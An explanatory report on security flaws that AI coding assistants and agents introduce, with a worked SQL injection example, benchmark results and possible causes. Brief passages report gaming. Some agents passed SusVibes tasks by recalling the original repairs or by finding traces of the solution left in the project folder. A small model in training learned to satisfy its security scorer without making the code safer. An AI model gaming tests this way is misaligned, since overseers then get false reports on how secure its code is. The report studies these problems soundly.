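# Security flaws introduced when developers rely on AI assistants for code and configuration

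## What counts as a security flaw introduced with an AI assistant?

In software development, an AI assistant is any tool built on a language model that writes or changes code or configuration for a developer. The simplest assistants complete the line the developer is typing, while the most capable, called coding agents, carry out a whole task over many steps. An assistant's output often works as the developer asked but still contains a security flaw, a weakness that lets someone read, change or destroy things the software's owner meant to protect.

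An AI assistant can introduce a security flaw in three ways. It can write code with a weakness in it, refer the developer to a package (a bundle of other people's code) that does not exist, or choose settings that leave a correct program open to unauthorized users. Programmers wrote insecure code and settings long before language models existed, and most of the terms for these flaws come from that period. The flaws can appear in anything developers build with an assistant, including agent safeguards, which are the sandboxes, permission checks and monitors that limit or watch AI agents.

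### How much code assistants write

The broadest current figures come from JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide. According to JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The most common tool was Anthropic's Claude Code, which 39% used at work, followed by GitHub Copilot at 21% and OpenAI's Codex at 16%.

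The same survey asked how developers had produced their code in the previous month. JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, agents wrote about 47% of it entirely, while developers wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These shares add up to 112%. Respondents picked a range for each category separately, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so the numbers are rough. They also depend on how well people remember a month of work. The shares varied widely among developers. About 22% left more than four-fifths of their code to agents, while those who mainly use C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand.

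Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve that code. It did not explain how Google calculates the share, and Google, too, sells AI coding tools. In October 2024 the share was just over a quarter, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026).

Measurements that do not rely on surveys or company statements are older. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-generated Python functions on 80 million GitHub contributions by 200,000 developers, partly because self-reported adoption can be inaccurate or biased. Its data end in 2024, before coding agents spread, so estimates of current use rely on surveys and company statements. These agree that assistants now write a large part of new software, but the exact share is uncertain.

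### From a request to running software

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks an assistant to let customers search their past orders by product name. The assistant writes a function that takes the search term and looks up matching orders in the shop's database. It lists the packages the function needs, such as one that connects to the database. It also writes a settings file that creates the database on a rented cloud server and sets which machines and accounts can access it. The developer looks over the work, runs some tests and accepts it. Automatic tools then download the packages, create the database and publish the new page online.

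An assistant introduces a vulnerability in code when it writes the function. A package hallucination is a reference to a package that does not exist. The assistant writes it into the list of packages, and it matters once someone tries to install the packages listed. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a correctly written system open, such as one that lets anyone read a database. The assistant writes it into the settings file, and it takes effect when the cloud provider creates the database.

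These flaws enter a project only if a developer accepts the assistant's output, and there is some reason to doubt that developers catch many of them at that point. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) quotes an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, yet fewer than half consistently checked it.

Coding agents reduce the developer's role further. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search a repository (the folder that holds a project's code), open and edit files, and run commands. The model uses the output of each command to choose its next action. Given the shop's request, an agent would read the existing code, write the function, install the packages, build the program, run the tests, fix what failed and hand over a finished change. With the necessary permissions, it could also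 apply the settings. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly delegate entire tasks to agents and review a shrinking share of the results. A developer would once have typed a package name into the terminal by hand, but an agent may now enter a wrong name without anyone reading it.

### One query, written two ways

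The shop's search function queries the database in SQL, the standard language for such requests. In both Python versions below, `user` is the logged-in customer's name and `item` is whatever that customer typed into the search box.

```python
# Version A: join pieces of text into a query
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = '" + user
           + "' AND item = '" + item + "'")

# Version B: a parameterised query
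db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = ? AND item = ?",
           (user, item))
```

Both versions would pass an ordinary functional test that logs in as a customer named Maria, searches for "lamp", and checks that the page lists Maria's lamp orders and nobody else's.

Now Maria types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` instead. Version A pastes this into the query, and the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = 'maria' AND item = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
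```

The quotation mark after "lamp" closes the text early, so the database treats the rest of what Maria typed as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row in the table, and the page lists every customer's orders. This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on the flaw, gives a similar example and a worse one, in which the attacker ends the query with a semicolon and adds a command to delete the table's contents. The second attack works on Microsoft SQL Server, which accepts several commands at once, but not on Oracle, which returns an error.

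Version B resists both attacks. The developer defines the SQL first, with question marks as placeholders, and passes the values separately. The database can then always distinguish code from data, according to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit. The database looks for a product whose name is literally `lamp' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

This is all well documented. The Python documentation's page on *sqlite3*, the language's own database module, shows the joined query, marked in a comment as something never to do, with the placeholder version directly below. MITRE's entry dates from 2006 and now describes a 2008 case in which a single attack string worked against many web servers running many different programs.

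The test missed the flaw because functional tests check that expected inputs give the expected results, and no customer would have an honest reason to type the input that exploits the weakness in version A. A tester might find the problem by chance, because a search for "men's shirt" also contains a stray quotation mark and would make version A fail with an error. But someone writing tests from the developer's request would have no particular reason to try that search, and an assistant that writes the tests along with the function works from the same request.

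### The terms that the example illustrates

Version A contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. Official definitions are at least as broad. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers weaknesses in a system's procedures and internal controls as well as in its implementation. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, says they can arise anywhere from design to deployment. An open database is therefore a vulnerability, just as a badly built query is.

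The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as SQL injection, which is number 89. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register lists individual flaws in particular products, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. If version A went into shop software that thousands of merchants install and a researcher reported the flaw, it could receive its own CVE record, which would give CWE-89 as its type. If nobody noticed the flaw, it would have no record, so CVE counts depend on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist.

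Developers look for such flaws with static analysis, which checks code for known insecure patterns without running it. A static analysis tool can trace the search term from the search box to the point where version A joins it to the query, and raise a warning. According to MITRE's entry, these tools often catch SQL injection, but they can also give false warnings and miss real flaws. They may warn about a query even though earlier code has already made the input safe. They may also miss an unsafe query that runs through a company's own helper function or an outside library, especially when the tool cannot inspect that library's code.

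The alternative is to run the program and attack it. Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, do this for web applications written by agents. They run prepared exploits that send hostile input, much like Maria's, and check whether records leak. A successful exploit proves that the vulnerability exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, since another input might have worked. The method therefore tends to make code look safer than it is.

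Researchers often summarize such tests with a secure pass rate, the share of attempts that show no sign of the flaw under test. If the measure ignores whether the code works, an empty file would pass a test for SQL injection. Sun and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the application passes its functional tests and withstands the exploits.

### Packages and settings

Developers build almost all software partly from ready-made components, which they download from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A short command containing the package's name downloads it and any other packages it needs, and the downloaded code then runs with much the same access as the developer's own. The developer is trusting the package by its name alone. Nearly anyone can publish a package on the large public registries under an unused name, so a plausible name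 is not evidence of a reputable author.

Settings have also become text. Administrators used to set up servers by hand, clicking through menus. With infrastructure as code, a developer describes the servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform or Kubernetes reads the files and creates what they describe. Language models are well suited to writing these files because they are text. A single line in one of them can determine who can reach a database. For example, a rule that allows connections from the address range `0.0.0.0/0` opens the database to the entire internet.

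As with the query, a functional test won't reveal the flaw, because the shop's website reaches its database whether the rule admits one machine or every machine. The same is true of permissions. OWASP's guide notes that giving an application's database account full administrator rights is easy and everything works, but strongly warns against it. Such a setting can also make a flaw in the code worse. An attacker who exploits version A can see other customers' purchases if the search function's account can only read orders, but may also be able to delete them if the account has administrator rights.

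### Ordinary use, without an attacker at the prompt

This report covers flaws that arise when a developer asks in good faith for working software and nobody is trying to manipulate the assistant. It excludes other real dangers, such as hidden instructions in a web page that an agent reads, poisoned training data, and people who ask a model for malware. Sun and colleagues similarly exclude attackers who plant vulnerable code for agents to imitate, although they point out that such an attack would exploit the same mechanism they study.

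An attacker may still exploit the flaw later, as with any vulnerability. In slopsquatting, for example, someone registers a package name that assistants tend to invent and waits for developers to install it. This counts as a flaw introduced with an assistant because the assistant produces the wrong name without the attacker's help.

### How often, compared with whom, and with what harm

People discussing the security of AI-written code often confuse three questions: how often the assistant's output is flawed, whether it is worse than what a person would have written, and whether the flaw does any harm. The shop's search function, with some invented numbers added, shows how these questions differ.

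If an assistant, given the request a hundred times, writes version A ten times, the absolute rate of flawed output is 10%. That figure helps developers decide how carefully to check the assistant's work, but deciding whether the shop should have used an assistant at all requires a comparison with its developers working alone. The assistant has made each search function safer on average if they would have written version A fifteen times in a hundred, and riskier if they would have written it five times. Even at the fifteen-in-a-hundred rate, a team that uses the assistant to build 200 functions in the time that 100 used to take ends up with 20 flawed ones instead of 15, because it builds twice as many.

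Whether a flaw causes harm depends on what happens after it is introduced. A reviewer may catch version A before release, or the function may end up in an internal tool that two employees use. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, a vulnerability does no harm unless someone is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it. On the shop's public website, attackers could reach it through the search box, which every customer can use. A CVE record shows that someone found and disclosed a flaw, but not whether anyone ever used it against a real system.

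Studies that seem to contradict each other have sometimes measured different things. Garousi and colleagues reviewed 24 empirical studies of the quality of AI-generated code and found both improvements and risks, including in security. They say the results are hard to compare partly because the studies used different datasets, tasks, metrics and evaluation methods. A laboratory test in which a model writes a hundred small programs can give a good estimate of how often those programs contain flaws. It doesn't show how that rate compares with people's unless the researchers add a human control group, and it can't measure actual harm because the programs are never deployed.

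## How often is AI-written code vulnerable in controlled tests?

In 2021, when GitHub Copilot was a new autocomplete tool, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave it 89 programming scenarios in which a careless completion would contain a well-known weakness. About 40% of the programs it completed were vulnerable. Researchers still cite that figure, among them Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, a test of newer tools. It never meant that 40% of everything Copilot wrote was vulnerable, because Pearce and colleagues had picked the scenarios for their risk. Their paper, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, covered 18 types of weakness, kept each task within one file and did not check whether the code worked, according to a comparison of benchmarks by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*

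Later tests give very different failure rates. The best models fail 27% of the tasks in one test, while the worst combination of model and agent fails 96% in another. Some of that difference comes from the assistants, but much of it comes from which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as a failure.

### How a test reaches its verdict

Researchers obtain tasks in two ways. Some write them from a catalogue of weaknesses such as CWE, choosing requests that a programmer could fulfil either safely or unsafely. Others find a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a vulnerability in a real project, return the project to an earlier state without the affected feature, and have the assistant write the feature again. These tasks are closer to professional work, but they include only features that a programmer once implemented insecurely.

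Most tests leave security out of the request, because a shop owner asking for a search box wouldn't mention SQL injection. The security company Veracode gives models no security guidance. Zhao and colleagues' feature requests don't mention security either, but their standard instructions to the agent include a general reminder to consider it, so their results don't quite show how an assistant performs without one.

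Researchers then need a way to decide whether the code is vulnerable. Static analysis is one option. It works even on fragments of code and may find flaws that nobody planned to test for, but it also produces false alarms. Chen and colleagues manually examined 120 programs that the scanner Semgrep had flagged. About 11% were truly vulnerable, 39% could be dangerous under particular conditions, and the remaining half were harmless. These were C and C++ programs from one benchmark, so the rate could be quite different for another scanner or language. Because the researchers examined only flagged programs, they could not estimate how many flaws Semgrep missed.

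Another way to test the code is to attack the running program with a prepared exploit, which detects only the flaw it was written to exploit. If an assistant writes a search function with a safe query but without checking that the customer is logged in, the SQL injection exploit fails and the function passes.

The last common method is the security unit test, a short automatic check that developers often add when they repair a flaw. For the shop, such a test might search for `lamp' OR 'a'='a` and confirm that no orders come back. Like an exploit, it covers one known flaw. Some tests are also too strict, accepting only the original developers' repair and rejecting others that are equally safe. Zhao and colleagues, who rely on these tests, inspected all of them by hand and rewrote the overly strict ones.

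### Small functions

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has published the longest series of results. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four programming languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java) with four types of flaw. In each task, the model writes a function from a comment describing it, and Veracode's own scanner then looks for the flaw.

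The four types are SQL injection, weak cryptography (encryption that attackers can break), cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays one visitor's text without neutralising it, and another visitor's browser runs it as code. In log injection, a program writes a visitor's text to its log unfiltered, which lets the visitor forge entries or hide real ones.

The table gives the share of tasks that passed the scan in each of four rounds. The 2025 breakdown comes from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the July 2026 figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October 2026 breakdown comes from Vonk's blog post *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), in which Vonk also checks Veracode's arithmetic.

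| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The average describes none of the four flaws well. Models avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography in more than four-fifths of the relevant tasks, but they introduce cross-site scripting and log injection at about the same rate. Judging by the October breakdown, those last two flaws account for about 85% of all failures. Some of these failures might do no harm in a finished product, since a scanner that checks only one function can't determine whether the rest of the program would filter the text. Results also varied by programming language. Models passed only 31% of the October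 tasks in Java, compared with 57% to 64% in the other three languages.

The best score on Veracode's 80-task benchmark rose by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in 2025 (Veracode, 2025), and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73% in October 2026 (Veracode, 2026). Veracode (2026) announced the October round as the first meaningful gain since 2025 and described it as breaking a previous high of 68%, the score of GPT-5.5, which led in July 2026.

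The rise in the average is larger but hard to interpret. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from a better set of models. Vonk also found that the 18 individual scores average 62%, but the four flaw types average only 50.4%. He suggests that the flaw types might have different numbers of tasks, but in the design Veracode described in the spring, each type has 20, so the two averages should match. They didn't match in the spring either, when the four types averaged 49% and the published figure was 55%. The breakdowns may include models from earlier rounds, which would also explain why they hardly change, but Vonk notes that Veracode has not published the weighting.

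Veracode has an obvious interest in the result. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-range model with the company's scanner is better than a top model without a scanner. This doesn't mean the scores are invented, but the company chose the flaws, wrote the tasks and built the tool that grades the code.

### Whole applications and changes to real projects

Coding agents now write much more than short functions. BaxBench, which Mark Vero and colleagues introduced in early 2025, tests models on whole web backends, the part of an application that runs on the server and handles its data. The model receives a description of the requests the server must answer and writes the backend. The researchers run functional tests and then attack the program with exploits designed by security experts. On average, they could exploit around half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

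Most professional programming involves changing existing software. SecRepoBench approximates this by removing part of a function in a real repository, around the place where developers once fixed a flaw, and having the model fill the gap. Chen and colleagues argue that this is still a completion exercise, because the model edits only one function and doesn't have to work out where the change belongs.

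Chen and colleagues' benchmark, SecureVibeBench, builds each task from a commit in which a person introduced a vulnerability. The agent receives the project as it stood just before that commit, along with a description of what the commit was supposed to achieve, and may edit any file. Finding the right commit is difficult because public records usually show when developers fixed a flaw, not when it first appeared. Chen and colleagues started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, traced candidate commits automatically, and confirmed each one by running a program designed to trigger the flaw against the code from before and after the commit. Further filtering left 105 tasks, all involving memory-handling errors.

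A solution counts as correct only if it behaves like the human programmer's version in all of the project's tests (434 on average). It counts as secure if the original trigger no longer works and Semgrep finds no new problem. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the open-source agent SWE-agent, produced working code in 46.7% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 23.8%. The average over 15 combinations of model and agent was 11.6%.

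Semgrep's false alarms can't explain scores that low. Working solutions whose only problem was a scanner warning made up 4.9% of all attempts. If half of those warnings were false, as in the sample the researchers checked by hand, the average secure score would rise by about 2.5 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes from more than 20,000 commits that repaired vulnerabilities. They kept only the repairs to Python projects that came with new tests, since those tests can reveal the flaw. They then removed the affected feature from the version just before the repair and had a language model write a request for it that does not mention security. For each task, they confirmed that the old, flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both. SusVibes has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. A typical solution is 175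 lines long, in a project of more than 200,000 lines.

In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version takes almost the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password. It passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

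In tests by Zhao and colleagues, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. For the other 11 combinations of agent and model, that share was between 3.8% and 12.9%.

### Two later studies that reuse the same tasks

Endor Labs, another security company, runs a public leaderboard called the Agent Security League. It uses a version of SusVibes with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects and adds measures against cheating. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) presents the leaderboard as an independent test of each new agent and model, but its scores do not independently confirm those of Zhao and colleagues because both rely on SusVibes tasks.

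Results on this benchmark shift when a different group runs nearly the same test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent, Zhao and colleagues report that 18.3% of solutions worked and 6.5% both worked and were secure, while Endor Labs reports 20.7% and 4.5%. A difference of two percentage points between models therefore means little.

The leaderboard is useful mainly because it covers newer models and the commercial agents that developers use. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, September 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, had taken first place. It wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks and working, secure code for 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, was a close second.

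Most combinations score much lower. Uvik, a software company, calculated medians for 24 combinations on an earlier version of the leaderboard and found 72.9% for working code and 14.8% for code that was both working and secure. Results also depend on the agent. When Endor Labs tested GPT-5.5 in two agents, the model ranked first for security in Cursor but tied for third in Codex.

In the other study, which appeared in July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested two of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets. According to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and free of the flaw being tested for. Checkmarx, which sells application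 security software, paid for the study and said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

Lagonsin does not say which of the two benchmarks produced these percentages. It was probably SusVibes, because he compares them with an earlier generation of systems that solved 44% to 61%, and Endor Labs reports that 61% was the best functional score in the first version of the SusVibes paper. If so, Kabanov's secure scores are well above the median of 14.8% that Uvik calculated for Endor Labs' leaderboard. The choice of models or Endor Labs' checks for cheating could explain the gap.

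All three companies benefit if developers believe that AI-written code needs more checking. But university researchers reported the gap between working and secure code on SusVibes before Endor Labs or Kabanov used the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with different tasks in different languages. Zhao and colleagues also had some commercial support, from HydroX AI, where one of them works.

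### Why 44% and two-thirds can both be true

In July 2026, Veracode reported that 44% of its tasks led to vulnerable code. Kabanov's results from the same month implied that 64% to 76% of answers were incorrect, insecure or both. The two figures are not directly comparable because Kabanov's counts incorrect answers even if they were secure.

Veracode reports the share of all tasks in which its scanner flags the generated function. It found that nearly all the code is free of syntax errors, but such code may still not do what the comment describes. A function that does nothing useful can therefore pass. Kabanov counts a broken answer as a failure even if it contains no vulnerability. Applying his rule to Veracode's tasks could lower the 56% pass rate but not raise it.

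The results for agents depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The first two columns below are published scores, and the rest are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

| Study and system | Works | Works and is secure | Fails on either count | Works but is insecure, of all attempts | Insecure, of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 88.2% | 45.2% | 79.3% |
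| Chen and colleagues: SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 76.2% | 22.9% | 49.0% |
| Haynes: Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 62.6% | 49.8% | 57.1% |

A writer could truthfully report the first system's failure rate as 88%, 79% or 45%. The last figure is almost the same as Veracode's, but only by coincidence. The final column is the most useful for a developer who runs the functional tests and discards whatever fails, because it gives the risk in the remaining code. In Chen and colleagues' row, "insecure" includes solutions with only a scanner warning.

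The reported rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as the denominator. In July, Veracode would have reported 17% of the code as vulnerable if it had tested only SQL injection, and 88% if it had tested only log injection. Its published figure was 44% because it tested four types of flaw in equal numbers. Nobody has shown that developers' requests contain these risks in similar proportions, and many requests involve none of them.

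SusVibes and SecureVibeBench cover more realistic work but are more selective. They include only tasks where the original programmer's code contained the flaw, so those programmers would have scored zero. They leave out features that programmers wrote safely the first time, which were presumably easier to get right. A secure score of 11.8% on these tasks shows that an agent often repeats mistakes people have made or makes similar ones. It does not mean that 88% of the features the agent adds to ordinary projects would be broken or vulnerable, and it can't show whether the agent is worse than the average programmer.

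The tasks also differ in size. An agent that writes 175 lines across two files has more chances to introduce a flaw than a model completing one function, but the tests for that larger change check mainly for one historical flaw and would miss most others.

### Are newer models improving?

Improvement on Veracode's tasks has been slow and uneven. Between July 2025 and October 2026, the pass rate rose from 13.5% to 18% for cross-site scripting and by about three percentage points for SQL injection, but did not change for log injection. The average pass rate rose from 56% to 62%, but the breakdown by type of flaw does not support treating this as a clear sign of progress.

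SecureVibeBench has only one published round of results, but it includes older and newer models from the same companies. Averaged over three agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that was both correct and secure for 7.3% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 17.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 6.0% and its GPT-5 scored 13.3%. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has only 105 tasks, but both companies' scores more than doubled.

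Scores have improved most on the SusVibes tasks. The best secure score published in Zhao and colleagues' paper was 12.9%. In April 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first score above 20%, and by September the record was 37.4%. Much of this gain comes from models completing more tasks of any kind, but the risk that working code is vulnerable has also fallen, from 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 57% for Claude Fable 5.1.

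Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code much more often than Claude Sonnet 4, but some of the additional working code was insecure. About 50% of its attempts therefore produced working but insecure code, slightly above the 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. A team that gives a newer agent the same number of difficult tasks would get far more solutions that are secure, and about as many that pass the functional tests but contain a security flaw.

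Newer models do not always write more secure code than their predecessors. To separate security from general ability, Zhao and colleagues compared four models only on the tasks that all four had solved. On these tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro solved many more tasks overall.

SusVibes scores may also be too high for recent models, because the tasks and their repairs are public and a model may have seen the secure version during training. When Endor Labs tested several new models in June 2026, Compagna (2026) found that some agents recalled the original developers' repairs and others found traces of the solution left in the project folder. Scoring errors had also raised some results. Endor Labs corrected the scores and tightened its checks. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports confirmed cheating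 on 38 of the 200 tasks, 33 of them through recall.

Undetected recall on 33 tasks would add at most 16.5 percentage points to a score. Subtracting all of that from Claude Fable 5.1's score would leave about 21%, still well above the best result in Zhao and colleagues' paper. Some of the progress on SusVibes is therefore probably real, unless recall is much more common than these checks detected. A firmer answer would require tasks that no model has seen. AutoBaxBuilder, a successor to BaxBench, uses language models to write new backend tasks and the exploits that test them, partly because older benchmarks end up in training data.

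## Why do models write flaws that they can recognise?

Models can often find the flaws in their own code when asked to look for bugs, so lack of knowledge explains only some of the failures in controlled tests. Researchers have proposed five other causes: insecure examples in the training data, training that rewards code for working, requests that don't mention security, missing information about who will call the code, and imitation of insecure code already in the project.

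The evidence for these causes is uneven. Experiments show that the wording of a request and the code around it change how often an assistant writes secure code. Training data has a measurable effect in small models. Rewards and missing information are plausible causes, but the evidence for them is indirect.

### Insecure examples in the training data

Language models learn to program largely from public code, some of which is insecure. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used the scanner Semgrep to check 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of code for training models. Semgrep flagged 5% of them. About a fifth of the flagged functions had security problems, and the others had defects such as useless code or files left open.

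To find out whether a model passes such defects on, they trained two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, one on all the functions and the other only on those that Semgrep had not flagged. Each copy then wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's, and the two copies were about equally good at writing working code.

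The effect on security alone was smaller. The published breakdown implies about 5,000 security warnings for the first copy and 2,800 for the second, a drop of 45%. Semgrep did both the filtering and the grading, so the experiment can't show whether the second copy avoided flaws that Semgrep misses.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, made a similar comparison with an older model and only five prompts. When asked to look up a user in a database, the model trained on all the code pasted the username into the query, like version A of the shop's search function, while the model trained on filtered code used placeholders, like version B. Most of the other answers didn't work, and Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

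Nobody outside the companies can repeat these experiments on commercial assistants, because their training data is usually secret. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) instead tested popular chatbots by requesting code that does the same job as a flawed pattern common on GitHub. The pattern allows path traversal, in which a visitor requests a file name containing steps such as `../` and receives files from outside the intended folder. The chatbots produced vulnerable code in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when asked for a secure version. These results are consistent with imitation, but people and models could also be making the same mistake independently.

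### Rewards for code that works

After learning from existing code, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. For programming tasks, the score often comes from running tests. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, attributes insecure output partly to an objective that rewards code for running and for doing what the request literally says.

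Code with a missing safeguard raises no error and passes the tests, as *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) observes, so the model is not penalised for leaving the safeguard out. To test this explanation directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with a reward for function alone and another with a reward for function and security.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using a reward based half on functional tests and half on a security score. They varied the source of the security score and measured how often the models wrote working, secure code on tasks with hidden tests.

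| Source of the security score | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to rate code security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks on the running program | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Le and colleagues devised the attack-based score themselves. With either of the other two scores, the smaller model's training reward kept rising while its results on the hidden tests eventually fell. It had apparently learned to satisfy the scorer without making the code safer. The choice of reward affects security, but every run included some kind of security score, so the experiment can't show how much harm a reward for functionality alone would do, or whether such rewards explain the flaws in commercial assistants.

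A reward for security alone would favour empty files, so *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that also favours code similar in length and structure to the model's original answer.

### Requests that leave security out

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how leaving security out of a request affects the code written by six open and six commercial models. Its main benchmark consists of requests that tend to produce vulnerable code. On the Python tasks, the commercial models wrote safe code only 10% to 33% of the time when the prompt did not mention security, and all six improved when it asked for secure code.

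Naming the likely weaknesses in the prompt helped much more than a general request. Xu and colleagues had a language model read each task and list the types of weakness likely to arise, without seeing any code or the answer key. They then added the list to the prompt, with a short description of each weakness and how to avoid it. The average share of safe code was 91.2%, compared with 33.9% for the general request. A list of randomly chosen weaknesses gave 44.2%, so mentioning security more does not fully explain the improvement.

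When the list contained only the weaknesses' names and CWE numbers, the share was still 88.0%. The models had to produce the safe code themselves, which suggests that they already had the knowledge to write it. Xu and colleagues call this "knowledge dormancy". These scores measure only security, but the method also raised the success rate from 49.7% to 69.6% on a benchmark that requires the code to work.

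In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' internal representations separated vulnerable code from secure code more accurately than the models' answers to ordinary prompts did. When the researchers used those representations to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote, its security score rose by 8.9% and slightly more of its code worked.

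### Missing information about callers and their rights

Some flaws depend on facts outside the code the assistant is writing. In one of 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an assistant wrote a function to update user profiles. The function took the user's ID from the incoming request instead of from the server's record of who was logged in, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing the ID.

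Flaws of this kind seem to be common. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* cites an audit of 200 applications built mainly by prompting, in which broken access control was the largest category of vulnerability. One reasonable explanation is that the assistant doesn't know who will call a function or what each caller may do, but neither source tests this by supplying the missing rules and checking whether the flaw disappears. The explanation may not fit the profile example, because hardly any website would want strangers to edit its users' profiles, and the assistant could have avoided that flaw without knowing anything special about the project.

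Missing information also can't explain the failures in Sun and colleagues' C and C++ experiment, because before using each task, they checked that the project contained everything an agent needed to write the code safely.

### Copying from the surrounding code

Sun and colleagues gave coding agents identical tasks in versions of a project that differed only in the security of the existing code, so they could attribute consistent differences in the agents' work to that code.

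In their first experiment, Sun and colleagues had the agent write a web backend in a folder next to other, finished applications. These neighbouring applications had no connection to the new one, and the prompt did not mention them. The 96 tasks combined 24 applications with four programming frameworks. The researchers prepared working secure and insecure versions of each neighbour, and also ran every task without neighbours. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, three times on each task.

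The agents wrote correct and secure code 3.4 percentage points less often beside insecure neighbours, and 4.4 points more often beside secure ones, than when they worked alone. The gap between the two settings averaged 7.8 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.5 points.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video tool FFmpeg. Sun and colleagues started with a collection of known memory flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. They looked for flaws where similar code existed elsewhere in the project, reviewed about 50 candidates by hand and kept 20. For each one, they deleted the code around the flaw and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the danger. They then made two versions of the project, one where the similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was not.

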